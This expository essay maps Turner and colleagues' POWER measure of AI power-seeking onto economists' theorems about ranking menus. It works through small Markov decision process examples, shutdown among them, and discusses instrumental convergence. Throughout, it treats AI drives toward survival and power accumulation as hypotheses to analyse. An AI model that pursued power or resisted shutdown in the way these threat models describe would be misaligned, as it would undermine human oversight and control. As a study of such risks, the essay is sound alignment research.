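# Formal measures of AI power as the expected value of the best choice from a menu

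## Background: goals, power and choosing between menus

A formal measure of an AI agent's power gives a number to each situation the agent could be in, with higher numbers where the agent could achieve more. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the best-known measure, POWER. It scores a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals the agent might have.

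Economists reached the same mathematical form from a different problem. In 1979 David Kreps studied how a person would rank menus when choosing a menu now and an option from it later, without yet knowing what they will want. Kreps and later economists proved exactly which rankings a formula of this kind can describe. Their theorems apply to measures of power if one treats a situation as a menu of possible futures. This link is derived from definitions and theorems published in two separate fields.

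### Why researchers wanted a measure of power

The interest in power began with a prediction about machines whose goals nobody knows. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including a drive to improve themselves. By "drives" he meant tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

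In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name and form. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Survival is an example, since an agent that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that wants to compute digits of pi can both usually get further if they continue to exist. Bostrom also listed keeping one's final goals unchanged, but with exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt honoring its agreements as a new final goal so that others will trust it.

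Much of this can be called power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) observes that staying alive and having resources, information and better cognition all make an agent more able to reach its goals. Turner and colleagues use "power" in this sense, to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power because it helps with many goals, and a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals are harder to pursue. Turner pointed out on the podcast AXRP that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able" and the noun "power".

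Turner also told AXRP that the project grew out of earlier work, in which Turner had penalized a simulated agent for changing its ability to achieve randomly generated goals. The penalty gave the agent a reason to walk around a box when the shorter path meant pushing the box irreversibly into a corner. Random goals have no obvious connection with what people care about, and Turner could not explain formally why the penalty helped. Turner developed the theory of POWER while trying to find out.

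Researchers disagree about whether AI agents will seek power, and partly about what the thesis claims. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals (Goal Realization), and that a wide range of agents would pursue those things (Goal Pursuit). Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophic risk requires a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A measure that averages success over goals bears directly on Goal Realization, but using it to predict what agents will do takes further argument.

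### Markov decision processes

Turner and colleagues define POWER inside a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting step by step in an environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The environment has two states, battery high and battery low. The robot's possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after an action. Searching on a high battery leaves it high with some probability and low otherwise, while searching on a low battery risks running flat and needing rescue. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

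A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy.

Rewards supply the goal. In the textbook the robot receives 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue, and its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Turner and colleagues use a slightly simpler scheme in which a reward function gives one number to each state, representing how good it is for the agent to be there. They also keep the environment and the goal apart. They start from a "rewardless" process, with states, actions and transitions only, into which one can plug any reward function at all. This separation is what allows them to hold a situation fixed and vary the goal. (A reward function only stands for a goal here. Nothing in the mathematics shows that a machine trained on a reward will come to want it.)

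The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. An exercise in the textbook shows that changing γ alone can change which choice is best. An agent at a fork goes left or right, returns to the fork, and repeats this forever. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing on the way back. Going right gives nothing immediately and a reward of 2 on the way back. The total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ²) for always going left and 2γ/(1 − γ²) for always going right. At γ = 0.9 these are about 5.3 and 9.5, so right is better. At γ = 0.5 they are equal, and below that left is better.

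The optimal value of a state, under a given reward function, is the highest expected total of discounted rewards an agent can get from that state onward. Suppose a state has two exits, each leading to a place where the agent stays forever, and the reward function gives those places 0.2 and 0.8 per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever in a place is worth ten times its reward per step, so on arrival the places are worth 2 and 8. An optimal agent takes the second exit, and the first adds nothing to the optimal value. If the reward function swapped the two numbers, the agent would take the first exit instead.

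Every finite Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy, but computing one can be impractical. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers available when they wrote. A measure built on optimal values therefore describes what an ideal planner could get out of a situation, which may be much more than any particular machine would get.

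### Rankings, utility functions and "as if"

Decision theory specifies when numbers can represent judgements of better and worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from a ranking, a relation of the form "B is at least as good as A". The two basic axioms are completeness, which requires that any two options can be compared, and transitivity, which requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. For a finite set of options, a utility function that matches the ranking exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive.

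This is a simple case of a representation theorem, which is a proof that a ranking obeys certain axioms exactly when a certain formula can describe it.

It makes no sense to average utilities that record only the order of the options. Suppose one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the options unchanged, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 against 3. Since POWER is an average, it needs utilities that record more than an order.

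Preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, determine how far apart outcomes are on a utility scale. In the encyclopedia's example, someone ranks a holiday in Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok next and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 3/4; if they get 1 and 5, it gets 4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, but once they are chosen, the person's preferences determine all the other values.

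In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries can be described as maximizing expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, exactly when it satisfies four axioms. These are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if an option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as that option. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

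Sensible people sometimes violate axioms like these, even though the axioms look harmless. Maurice Allais found a famous case in the 1950s. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so Independence implies that anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 should also prefer the 34% chance of $2,400. Someone with both preferences cannot be maximizing expected utility, at least if only the dollar amounts matter.

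According to another encyclopedia entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers act as if they maximize expected utility, but they need not do so explicitly or even have the concept. The holidaymaker has no table of numbers in mind. The representation theorem shows only that some table would produce the same ranking.

The words "exactly when" mean that the theorem also works in reverse. Economists usually start with axioms that seem reasonable and derive the formula from them. With measures of power the formula comes first, and anyone who adopts it also accepts every axiom on the list, even if they have never examined them.

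Each person's zero point and unit of utility can be chosen freely, so two people's utilities cannot be added or compared without a further assumption. The same limit applies to an average over goals, which adds the utilities of different goals and so requires someone to decide how their scales compare.

### Choosing a menu now and a meal later

Kreps applied this method to choices made in two stages. In the standard example, a diner books a restaurant table in the afternoon and orders in the evening. One restaurant serves only steak, another only fish, and a third serves both. In the afternoon the diner chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and in the evening chooses one option from it.

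If the diner is certain to want steak, a menu with steak and fish is as good as one with only steak, and any menu is worth as much as its best dish. Now suppose the diner is equally likely to want steak or fish by evening, and that the wanted dish is worth 1 and the other 0. A menu with only one of the dishes has an expected value of 1/2, while a menu with both is worth 1 because the diner will get the wanted dish either way. If each dish had a fixed value and a menu were worth only as much as its best dish, the menu with both would tie with one of the others, so no fixed values can produce this ranking. Describing this diner therefore requires at least two possible later utility functions, here called tastes. Kreps's theorem recovers such a list of tastes from the ranking of menus alone.

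The options on a menu can also be lotteries. If the kitchen may run out of fish, ordering it might mean a 90% chance of fish and a 10% chance of an omelette. Tarsney describes an agent's position in much the same way, using a decision tree, which is a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. Each strategy for the whole tree determines a lottery over those outcomes, so the tree offers a set of lotteries. An agent that maximizes expected utility can choose between two branches by comparing only the sets of lotteries they offer.

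States in a Markov decision process work similarly. Following a policy from a given state leads to a lottery over future states, and the state's menu is the set of all such lotteries available to the agent. Picking a policy corresponds to ordering a dish, and a reward function corresponds to a taste. The interpretation differs, however, because the diner is unsure of their own future wants, while an AI agent may have a definite goal that the researcher measuring its power does not know.

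### Two questions about measures of power

This comparison shows which axioms someone accepts by using a measure like POWER. Any measure that gives every state a number satisfies completeness, since any two numbers can be compared. Completeness is a substantive claim about power because it implies that, of any two situations, either one gives the agent more power or both give exactly the same amount.

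The other question is whether a measure of general power needs a goal distribution, a set of probabilities over the reward functions an agent might have. POWER does, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge how much it depends on that distribution. If all the probability is on a reward for being in a dead-end state such as shutdown, that state has the most POWER. This is hardly what people mean by power, but ruling it out requires choosing a different distribution and defending the choice. Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about the agent's final goals, and finds that some options then cannot be ranked by power.

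To answer both questions, we first rewrite POWER as the value of choosing from a menu. We then use the economists' theorems to find its axioms and how much we can infer from a ranking about the goals behind it. Finally, we cover attempts to measure power without a goal distribution, and what the results mean for the claim that AI agents will seek power.

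## Rewriting POWER as a choice from a menu

### Counting visits to states

Rewriting POWER as a choice from a menu starts with describing what each policy leads to, without reference to any goal. Turner and colleagues use the visit distribution, which lists how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state under a given policy. Being in a state now counts 1, being there in one step counts γ, in two steps γ², and so on. When the next state is random, each possible visit is weighted by its probability.

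Let e_s be the list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state, and let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the agent's probabilities of being in each state after one, two, three or more steps. The visit distribution of a policy that starts from s is then

f = e_s + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + γ³P₃ + …

Suppose the agent moves from s to another state A and stays there forever. At γ = 0.9, the agent's visit distribution has a 1 for s and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for A. These entries add up to 10, and the entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is in exactly one state at each step.

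F(s) is the set of visit distributions that policies can produce from s. Turner and colleagues include only policies that always take the same action in a given state.

The reward function can be written as a list r with one reward per state. The value of a policy is then f·r, the sum of each entry of f times the matching entry of r. If s has reward 0.3 and A has reward 0.8, moving to A and staying there is worth 1 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5. This is the total discounted reward from the previous section, grouped by state instead of by time. The optimal value of s is the largest f·r for any f in F(s). In this product, r represents the goal, and f captures everything about the environment, the policy and the discount rate.

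### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues begin with the average optimal value of a state. Draw a reward function r from the goal distribution D, find the largest f·r, and average over all the draws:

average optimal value of s = E[ max f·r ], with f ranging over F(s) and r drawn from D.

They see two problems with this as a measure of power. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it starts in, which it can do nothing about. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, since the entries of f add up to 1/(1 − γ). Their definition of POWER removes the starting visit and rescales what is left:

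POWER(s, γ) = E[ max (1 − γ)/γ × (f − e_s)·r ], again with f ranging over F(s) and r drawn from D.

The rescaling doesn't affect which of two states ranks higher, because at a given γ it multiplies every state's score by the same number, but the subtraction can. Suppose two rooms have doors to exactly the same places, and the agent has to leave on its first move and can never come back. If the goals in D give the first room an average reward of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the first has an average optimal value 0.8 higher, although the agent can do exactly the same things from either. The subtraction removes this difference, so the rooms have equal POWER. In restating the definition, Thorstad explains that the subtraction is there so that power reflects only the ability to shape future states.

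However, only the first visit drops out. If the agent can stay where it is, or leave and come back, the later visits still count.

### From policies to lotteries

Now take any visit distribution f in F(s) and apply the same subtraction and rescaling to it, leaving the reward function aside. Call the result m:

m = (1 − γ)/γ × (f − e_s) = (1 − γ) × (P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …)

No entry of m is negative, because every term on the right is a probability multiplied by a positive number. The entries of f add up to 1/(1 − γ), so those of f − e_s add up to 1/(1 − γ) − 1 = γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives m, whose entries therefore add up to 1. So m is a probability distribution over states, or in other words a lottery.

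To picture this lottery, suppose the agent follows its policy and the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Each state's entry in m is the probability that the process ends there. At γ = 0.9, the process lasts ten steps on average. The probabilities in m therefore come partly from chance in the environment and partly from the random time at which the process ends. Even an agent that moves deterministically back and forth between two states has a lottery with some probability on each.

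Write M(s, γ) for the menu of s, the set of all these lotteries. Substituting m into the definition gives

POWER(s, γ) = E[ max m·r ], with m ranging over M(s, γ) and r drawn from D.

This is exactly the same quantity as before. The product m·r is the expected reward of the lottery m, so each reward function ranks lotteries by expected utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Each part of the formula now has a counterpart in the restaurant example:

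| Choosing a menu | Measuring POWER |
|---|---|
| An outcome, such as eating fish | Being in a particular state |
| An option on the menu, possibly a lottery | The lottery m that a policy leads to |
| The menu | M(s, γ), all such lotteries available from s |
| A taste the diner may have by evening | A reward function r |
| The probability of that taste | The probability of r under D |
| Ordering the best dish for that taste | Following an optimal policy for r |
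| The expected best choice | POWER |

The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini studied menus of lotteries in 2001. Their "additive" formula finds the expected utility of a menu's best lottery under each possible taste, then takes a weighted sum. POWER has this form, with the probabilities in D as its weights. A review of economists' models of ignorance, *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), reports that the form is available when the ranking of menus satisfies Independence in particular. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) also uses the form, averaging a menu's value under each belief over a probability distribution on beliefs. There the chooser is unsure what they will come to believe, whereas with POWER the goal is unknown.

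The match is algebraically exact, but the two settings differ in a way that affects how the theorems apply. Economists assume a ranking of every possible menu. An environment with eight states has at most eight menus at a given discount rate, so some menus an economist would ask about may not belong to any state. The formula can still assign those menus a number, because it doesn't require a menu to come from a state. Anyone who uses POWER with a fixed D has therefore ranked all menus, including any that no state has.

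Taking the maximum also assumes that the agent can find the best option. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They describe an environment with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. From one state, half the actions lead to one final place and half to another. A second state can lead to three final places, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those actions. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first state scores 2/3 and the second 3/4, but an agent that can find only the easy final place from the second state would average 1/2 there.

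Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the one the agent would actually follow. The variant measures the expected value of the agent's choice, which may not be the best on the menu, so theorems about the expected value of the best choice do not automatically apply to it.

### Three states and their menus

The main example in Turner and colleagues' paper is a small environment without chance. At the start, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right, and it can never leave a room once inside. Each room has two places of interest, here called L1 and L2 on the left and R1 and R2 on the right. On the right, the agent can stay at either place indefinitely or move to the other. On the left, it can stay at L1, but if it goes to L2 it has to return to L1 on the next step.

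Let D be the distribution under which each state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Shutdown has only one possible future, so its menu has one option. The visit distribution is 1/(1 − γ) for shutdown and 0 for every other state, which corresponds to a lottery that gives shutdown with certainty. The score is therefore the average reward of one state, 1/2.

From R1, staying put gives the lottery "R1 with certainty". Moving to R2 and staying there gives "R2 with certainty", because the starting visit to R1 no longer counts. The agent could also alternate between the two. It would then be in R1 at the start and after every even number of steps, and in R2 after every odd number, so its visit distribution has 1/(1 − γ²) for R1 and γ/(1 − γ²) for R2. Subtracting the starting visit and rescaling gives

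probability of R1 = γ/(1 + γ), probability of R2 = 1/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.5 these are 1/3 and 2/3. The expected reward of alternating always lies between the rewards of R1 and R2, so it is never higher than the reward of staying in the better one. The score is therefore the expected value of the larger of two draws. The chance that both draws are below x is x², so the larger one has probability density 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, or 2/3.

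From L1, the agent can stay or alternate with L2. The menu contains "L1 with certainty" and a lottery with probability γ/(1 + γ) on L1 and 1/(1 + γ) on L2. It does not contain "L2 with certainty". If L2 has the higher reward, the agent alternates, and otherwise it stays at L1. In both cases the best lottery is worth

(γ × reward of L1 + larger of the two rewards)/(1 + γ).

The average reward of L1 is 1/2 and the average of the larger reward is 2/3, so the score is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.5 this is about 0.61. For every γ between 0 and 1, L1 scores higher than shutdown (1/2) and lower than R1 (2/3). This agrees with the intuition that being able to stay in either of two places is worth more than being able to visit one of them every other step.

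### Changing the discount rate changes the menus

The score of L1 depends on γ, even though D does not, because γ changes the second lottery on the menu. When γ is close to 0, nearly all the weight is on the next step, when the agent can be at L2. The second lottery is then nearly all L2, and the score is close to 2/3. When γ is close to 1, an alternating agent spends about half of its weighted time at each place. The lottery is then about half L1 and half L2, and the score falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58.

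A change in γ can also reverse the order of two states. Suppose that from one state the agent can move directly to either of two places and stay there. This state scores 2/3 at every γ. From another state, the agent first has to spend one step in a corridor, after which it can choose among three places to stay. Each lottery on its menu has probability 1 − γ on the corridor and γ on one of the three places. The average reward in the corridor is 1/2, and the average of the largest of three draws is 3/4, so the score is

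(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

At γ = 0.5 this is 0.625, which is below 2/3. At γ = 0.9 it is 0.725, which is above 2/3. The two scores are equal at γ = 2/3. So even when D is fixed, which state gives the agent more power depends on how much the future counts.

In the POWER formula, the discount rate γ belongs with the environment, because it determines which lotteries are available. Impatience can also be treated as part of an agent's goal, since Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function at one discount rate, there is a reward function with the same optimal policies at any other rate. But the second reward function is generally different from the first, and POWER keeps the reward distribution D fixed when γ changes.

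### Changing the goal distribution can reverse the order

The ranking of shutdown, L1 and R1 used a D that treats all states alike. A D concentrated on a reward for shutdown would rank shutdown first, and Turner and colleagues note that D can likewise be chosen to rank L1 or R1 first.

A single goal can also turn the whole ranking upside down. Let the reward be 1 for shutdown, 1/2 for L1 and 0 everywhere else, and let D put probability 1 on this reward function. The averaging then does nothing, and each state's score is the expected reward of its best lottery:

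| State | Its menu | Score with even, independent rewards (γ = 0.5) | Score with the single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | shutdown with certainty | 0.50 | 1 |
| L1 | L1 with certainty; 1/3 L1 and 2/3 L2 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| R1 | R1 with certainty; R2 with certainty; 1/3 R1 and 2/3 R2 | 0.67 | 0 |

The menus are the same in both columns. R1 has more options than shutdown, but with this goal none of them is worth anything.

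Shutdown can rank above the other options even if D doesn't make it the agent's certain goal. Suppose that with probability q the agent's goal is to be shut down, with a reward of 1 for shutdown and 0 elsewhere, and that otherwise its rewards are even and independent as before. Shutdown now scores q + (1 − q)/2 and R1 scores (1 − q) × 2/3. These are equal at q = 1/7, so shutdown has more POWER than R1 when q is above about 14%. Against L1 at γ = 0.5, the tie is at q = 10%. A researcher who thinks designers might well build an agent that accepts being switched off, and who puts that belief into D, could therefore get the opposite ranking from a colleague who uses the even distribution, even if both calculate correctly.

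A POWER score depends on the goal distribution as well as on R1, so calling it "the power of R1" is incomplete. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing states across many rearrangements of the same distribution, which gives a different kind of result from a POWER score.

### The shape of a menu

POWER also has a geometric meaning. With three possible outcomes, the lotteries over them form a triangle. Each corner is a lottery that gives one outcome with certainty, and each point inside gives all three some chance. A menu is a set of points in the triangle. A reward function corresponds to the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, and the best lottery is the point on the menu furthest in that direction. With more outcomes, the same description applies to a higher-dimensional shape.

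Mathematicians call the function that records how far a set extends in each direction its support function. In Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, POWER accordingly appears as the "prior-averaged support function" of the set of futures an agent can bring about, where the prior is D. (Strictly, m·r is the distance multiplied by the length of r, so a goal with larger differences between its rewards has more influence on the average.)

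Only the outer corners of a menu therefore affect its POWER. For example, a lottery might give a 30% chance of one lottery on the menu and a 70% chance of another. Under any reward function, the mixture's expected reward is 0.3 times that of the first plus 0.7 times that of the second. This cannot exceed the better of the two, so adding the mixture to the menu never changes POWER. The same is true of adding all possible mixtures, which gives the convex hull, so a menu and its convex hull have the same POWER under every D.

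Alternating between R1 and R2 is one of these mixtures, so it never affected the score of R1. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and prove that removing them leaves every optimal value unchanged. They can ignore policies that randomize for the same reason. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, it gets a mixture of two lotteries already on the menu. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini build this into their theory of menus. According to *Closure operators* (2022), they require a ranking to respect the operation that replaces a menu with its convex hull.

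In the three-state example, the hull of R1's menu is the whole line from "R1 with certainty" to "R2 with certainty". The hull of L1's menu starts at "L1 with certainty" and covers a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the line towards "L2 with certainty". Shutdown's menu is a single point. With even, independent rewards, each state's score is 1/2 plus 1/6 of the fraction of the line that its menu covers. That fraction is 1 for R1, two thirds for L1 at γ = 0.5, and 0 for shutdown.

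So the number of options is a poor guide to POWER. A thousand new policies add nothing if their lotteries all fall inside the existing hull, but one whose lottery falls outside it can raise POWER, provided D gives some probability to goals that favor it. Turner and colleagues also show that no state's POWER can exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over D. A state reaches this limit if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and stay wherever it goes, and the hull of such a menu contains every possible lottery. With n states and independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit is n/(n + 1), which is 8/9 for the eight states of the example.

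A menu can extend far without being wide, and Oberman objects to POWER on this ground. A state in which the agent receives high rewards whatever it does has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing. Its menu is a single point far out in the directions D makes likely. If the goals in D give a dead end an average reward of 0.9, its POWER is 0.9. A state like R1, whose two places to stay have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, has a POWER of only 2/3. Subtracting the starting reward does not help, because the agent is stuck in the dead end and collects the same reward on every later step.

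The objection is weaker when D gives every state the same average reward. Every menu with one lottery then has the same score, 1/2 in the example, and anything above that comes from being able to choose. For other distributions, one could subtract the value of the best lottery the agent could commit to before learning its goal. Dead ends would then score 0, as Oberman's objection seems to require. But if D contained only one goal, the agent would have nothing to learn, so every state would score 0, even one from which the agent could go anywhere.

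## From a ranking of menus to a distribution over goals

To compute POWER, a researcher picks a goal distribution and derives a ranking of menus from it. Economists instead start with a ranking, such as a diner's ranking of restaurants, and ask whether any list of tastes would produce it.

### Kreps's axioms

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, answered the question for menus of ordinary options, with no lotteries. Suppose a diner ranks every nonempty menu that can be made from a finite set of dishes. Then x ≽ y means that menu x is at least as good as menu y, x ≻ y means that x is strictly better, and x ~ y means that the two are equally good. The menu x ∪ y has every dish that is on x or y.

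Kreps assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, and adds two axioms. One is Monotonicity: if every dish on x is also on y, then y ≽ x. The other is that worthless additions stay worthless. If adding y to x gains nothing, then adding y to any larger menu that contains x gains nothing either:

if x ~ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ~ x ∪ y ∪ z, for every menu z.

Kreps's theorem is that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a list of tastes u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for which the formula

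V(x) = max u₁ + max u₂ + … + max uₙ

gives higher numbers to better menus. Each maximum is the utility of the best dish on x under that taste. The formula has no separate probabilities, because one can multiply each taste's utilities by its probability beforehand.

For example, suppose a diner has a 90% chance of wanting steak and a 10% chance of wanting chicken, and the wanted dish is worth 1 and the other 0. Weighted by probability, steak is worth 0.9 and chicken 0 under the steak taste, while steak is worth 0 and chicken 0.1 under the chicken taste. A menu with only steak is therefore worth 0.9, one with only chicken is worth 0.1, and one with both is worth 1. This ranking satisfies Monotonicity because the menu with both dishes is the best. It also satisfies the rule about worthless additions because each dish improves a menu that lacks it.

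This diner gains 0.1 from adding chicken to a steak menu, which a single taste can't explain. With a single taste, the union of two menus is just as good as the better of the two, so if x ≽ y, then x ~ x ∪ y.

The rule about worthless additions matters once there are three dishes. If adding chicken to a menu of only steak gains nothing, then steak must be at least as good as chicken under every taste, because otherwise chicken would raise the maximum for some taste. Adding chicken to a menu of steak and tofu therefore gains nothing either.

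Suppose a host cares only about offering the full range, and values a menu at 1 if it has all three dishes and at 0 otherwise. This ranking satisfies Monotonicity. But adding chicken to a menu with only steak gains nothing, while adding it to a menu with steak and tofu gains 1. No list of tastes, of any length and with any utilities, can reproduce this ranking.

### Building tastes out of a ranking

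The harder half of the theorem is constructing tastes from a ranking that satisfies the axioms. The proof begins with a relation between menus, in which menu x dominates menu y if x ~ x ∪ y, meaning that someone who has x gains nothing from also having y.

For each menu x, let f(x) be the largest menu that x dominates. It consists of x and every dish that is worthless as an addition to x. The second axiom implies that adding all these dishes at once is still worthless. If chicken and tofu are each worthless as additions to x, then chicken is also worthless as an addition to x with tofu. So x with both is as good as x with tofu, which is as good as x. Repeating this step for each further dish gives x ~ f(x).

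The proof then makes one taste for each of these largest menus. The taste gives 0 to every dish on f(x) and a single positive number to every dish that is not on it. A diner with this taste is satisfied by anything outside f(x) and by nothing inside it. (If f(x) contains every dish, there is nothing outside it and no taste is needed.)

If menu y does at least as well as menu x under all of these tastes, then y ≽ x. Menu y scores 0 under the taste made from f(y), so x must score 0 there too, which means that every dish on x is in f(y). Therefore y dominates x, and by Monotonicity y ~ x ∪ y ≽ x.

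In the remaining pairs, each menu does better than the other under some taste, so their order depends on how large the positive numbers are. A menu falls short of the highest possible score by the sum of the numbers for all the largest menus that contain it. The construction therefore assigns numbers to the largest menus from best to worst. Any largest menu that strictly contains another is strictly better, so it gets its number before the menu it contains. Each menu's own number can then raise its shortfall to any sufficiently high level, and choosing higher levels for worse menus reproduces the whole ranking.

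In the steak and chicken example, neither dish dominates the other. The largest menu that steak dominates is steak alone, which produces a taste for chicken only, and chicken likewise produces a taste for steak only. Steak ranks above chicken, so the steak taste must have the larger number. The numbers could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.6 and 0.4, so the diner's probabilities can't be determined from the order of these three menus.

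### Menus of lotteries

Kreps's theorem is not enough for POWER, because the options on a state's menu are lotteries. If each lottery counted as a separate dish, a person could rank them in any order, for example by liking steak and chicken but hating a coin toss between the two. A reward function rules this out, because it assigns the coin toss the average of the two rewards.

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) therefore studied rankings of menus of lotteries and required that a lottery's value under every taste be its expected utility. They started with a finite list of outcomes and defined a menu as any nonempty set of lotteries over those outcomes.

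The axioms use mixtures of menus. For a number λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λx + (1 − λ)z contains every lottery formed by combining a lottery from x with weight λ and a lottery from z with weight 1 − λ. If x has two lotteries and z has three, the mixture has up to six.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | Any two menus are comparable, and the comparisons are transitive | If x ≻ y, then not y ≻ x; and for every z, x ≻ z or z ≻ y |
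| Continuity | A small enough change to a menu does not reverse a strict ranking | For every x, the menus with y ≻ x form an open set, and so do those with x ≻ y |
| Nontriviality | Some menu is better than some other | x ≻ y for some x and y |
| Independence | Mixing two menus with a third, in the same proportion, keeps their order | If x ≻ y, then λx + (1 − λ)z ≻ λy + (1 − λ)z, for every z and every λ above 0 |
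| Monotonicity | Adding options never makes a menu worse | If x ⊆ y, then y ≽ x |
| Indifference to randomization | Being able to randomize among the options adds nothing and costs nothing | x ~ the convex hull of x |

Continuity requires a way to measure distance between menus. The distance between two menus is the greatest distance from any lottery on either menu to the nearest lottery on the other.

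Indifference to randomization follows from Independence, so it need not be a separate assumption. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) give a short proof in *Supplement to "Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space"*. Let H be the convex hull of x. With K possible outcomes, every lottery in H is a mixture of at most K lotteries from x, so at least one of these has a weight of 1/K or more. Any lottery in H is therefore a mixture of a lottery from x, with weight 1/K, and another lottery in H. For example, a 70% chance of steak and a 30% chance of chicken is an equal mixture of steak for certain and a lottery with a 40% chance of steak and a 60% chance of chicken.

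So when λ is 1/K or less, λx + (1 − λ)H is the same menu as H. If x were strictly better than H, Independence would make λx + (1 − λ)H strictly better than λH + (1 − λ)H. But both of these menus are H, so H would be strictly better than itself, which is impossible. The same argument shows that x cannot be worse than H.

Indifference to randomization does not imply Independence, which is a much stronger assumption. Dekel and colleagues show that a ranking can be described with expected-utility tastes if it satisfies indifference to randomization, weak order, continuity and nontriviality. However, those tastes might not be combined by adding. For example, a cautious diner might judge a menu by the taste it serves worst.

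Suppose this cautious diner may want steak or chicken, with the wanted dish worth 1 and the other 0. A menu whose only option is a 90% chance of steak and a 10% chance of chicken is worth 0.1 to them, which is its value if they want chicken. A menu with only steak is worth 0. Mixing each menu half and half with certain chicken turns the first into a 45% chance of steak and a 55% chance of chicken, worth 0.45, and the second into an even chance of each dish, worth 0.5. This reversal violates Independence, so no average over tastes can describe the diner's ranking.

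### Why a mixture stands for a coin toss between menus

Independence is plausible for ordinary lotteries because a mixture of them is itself a gamble. The meaning of a mixture of two menus is less obvious. Dekel and colleagues argue that a rational person should treat it as a lottery that determines which menu they will get.

Suppose a coin toss decides where the diner eats. Heads means a restaurant that serves steak and chicken, and tails means a café that serves only omelettes. After the toss, the diner orders whatever they want from the menu. If they turn out to prefer steak to chicken, they have an even chance of steak or an omelette. If they prefer chicken, they have an even chance of chicken or an omelette.

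The mixture of the two menus contains exactly these two lotteries, but the diner now has to order before the coin lands, by choosing either "steak if heads, omelette if tails" or "chicken if heads, omelette if tails". A diner whose evening taste obeys the independence axiom for lotteries will choose the steak plan exactly when they prefer steak to chicken. Under every such taste they get the same lottery as if they had ordered after the toss, so the mixture is worth as much to them as the coin toss between menus.

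Given this equivalence, Independence for menus is the usual Independence axiom. If x ≻ y, then "x if heads, z if tails" should be better than "y if heads, z if tails", because the two differ only when the coin lands heads.

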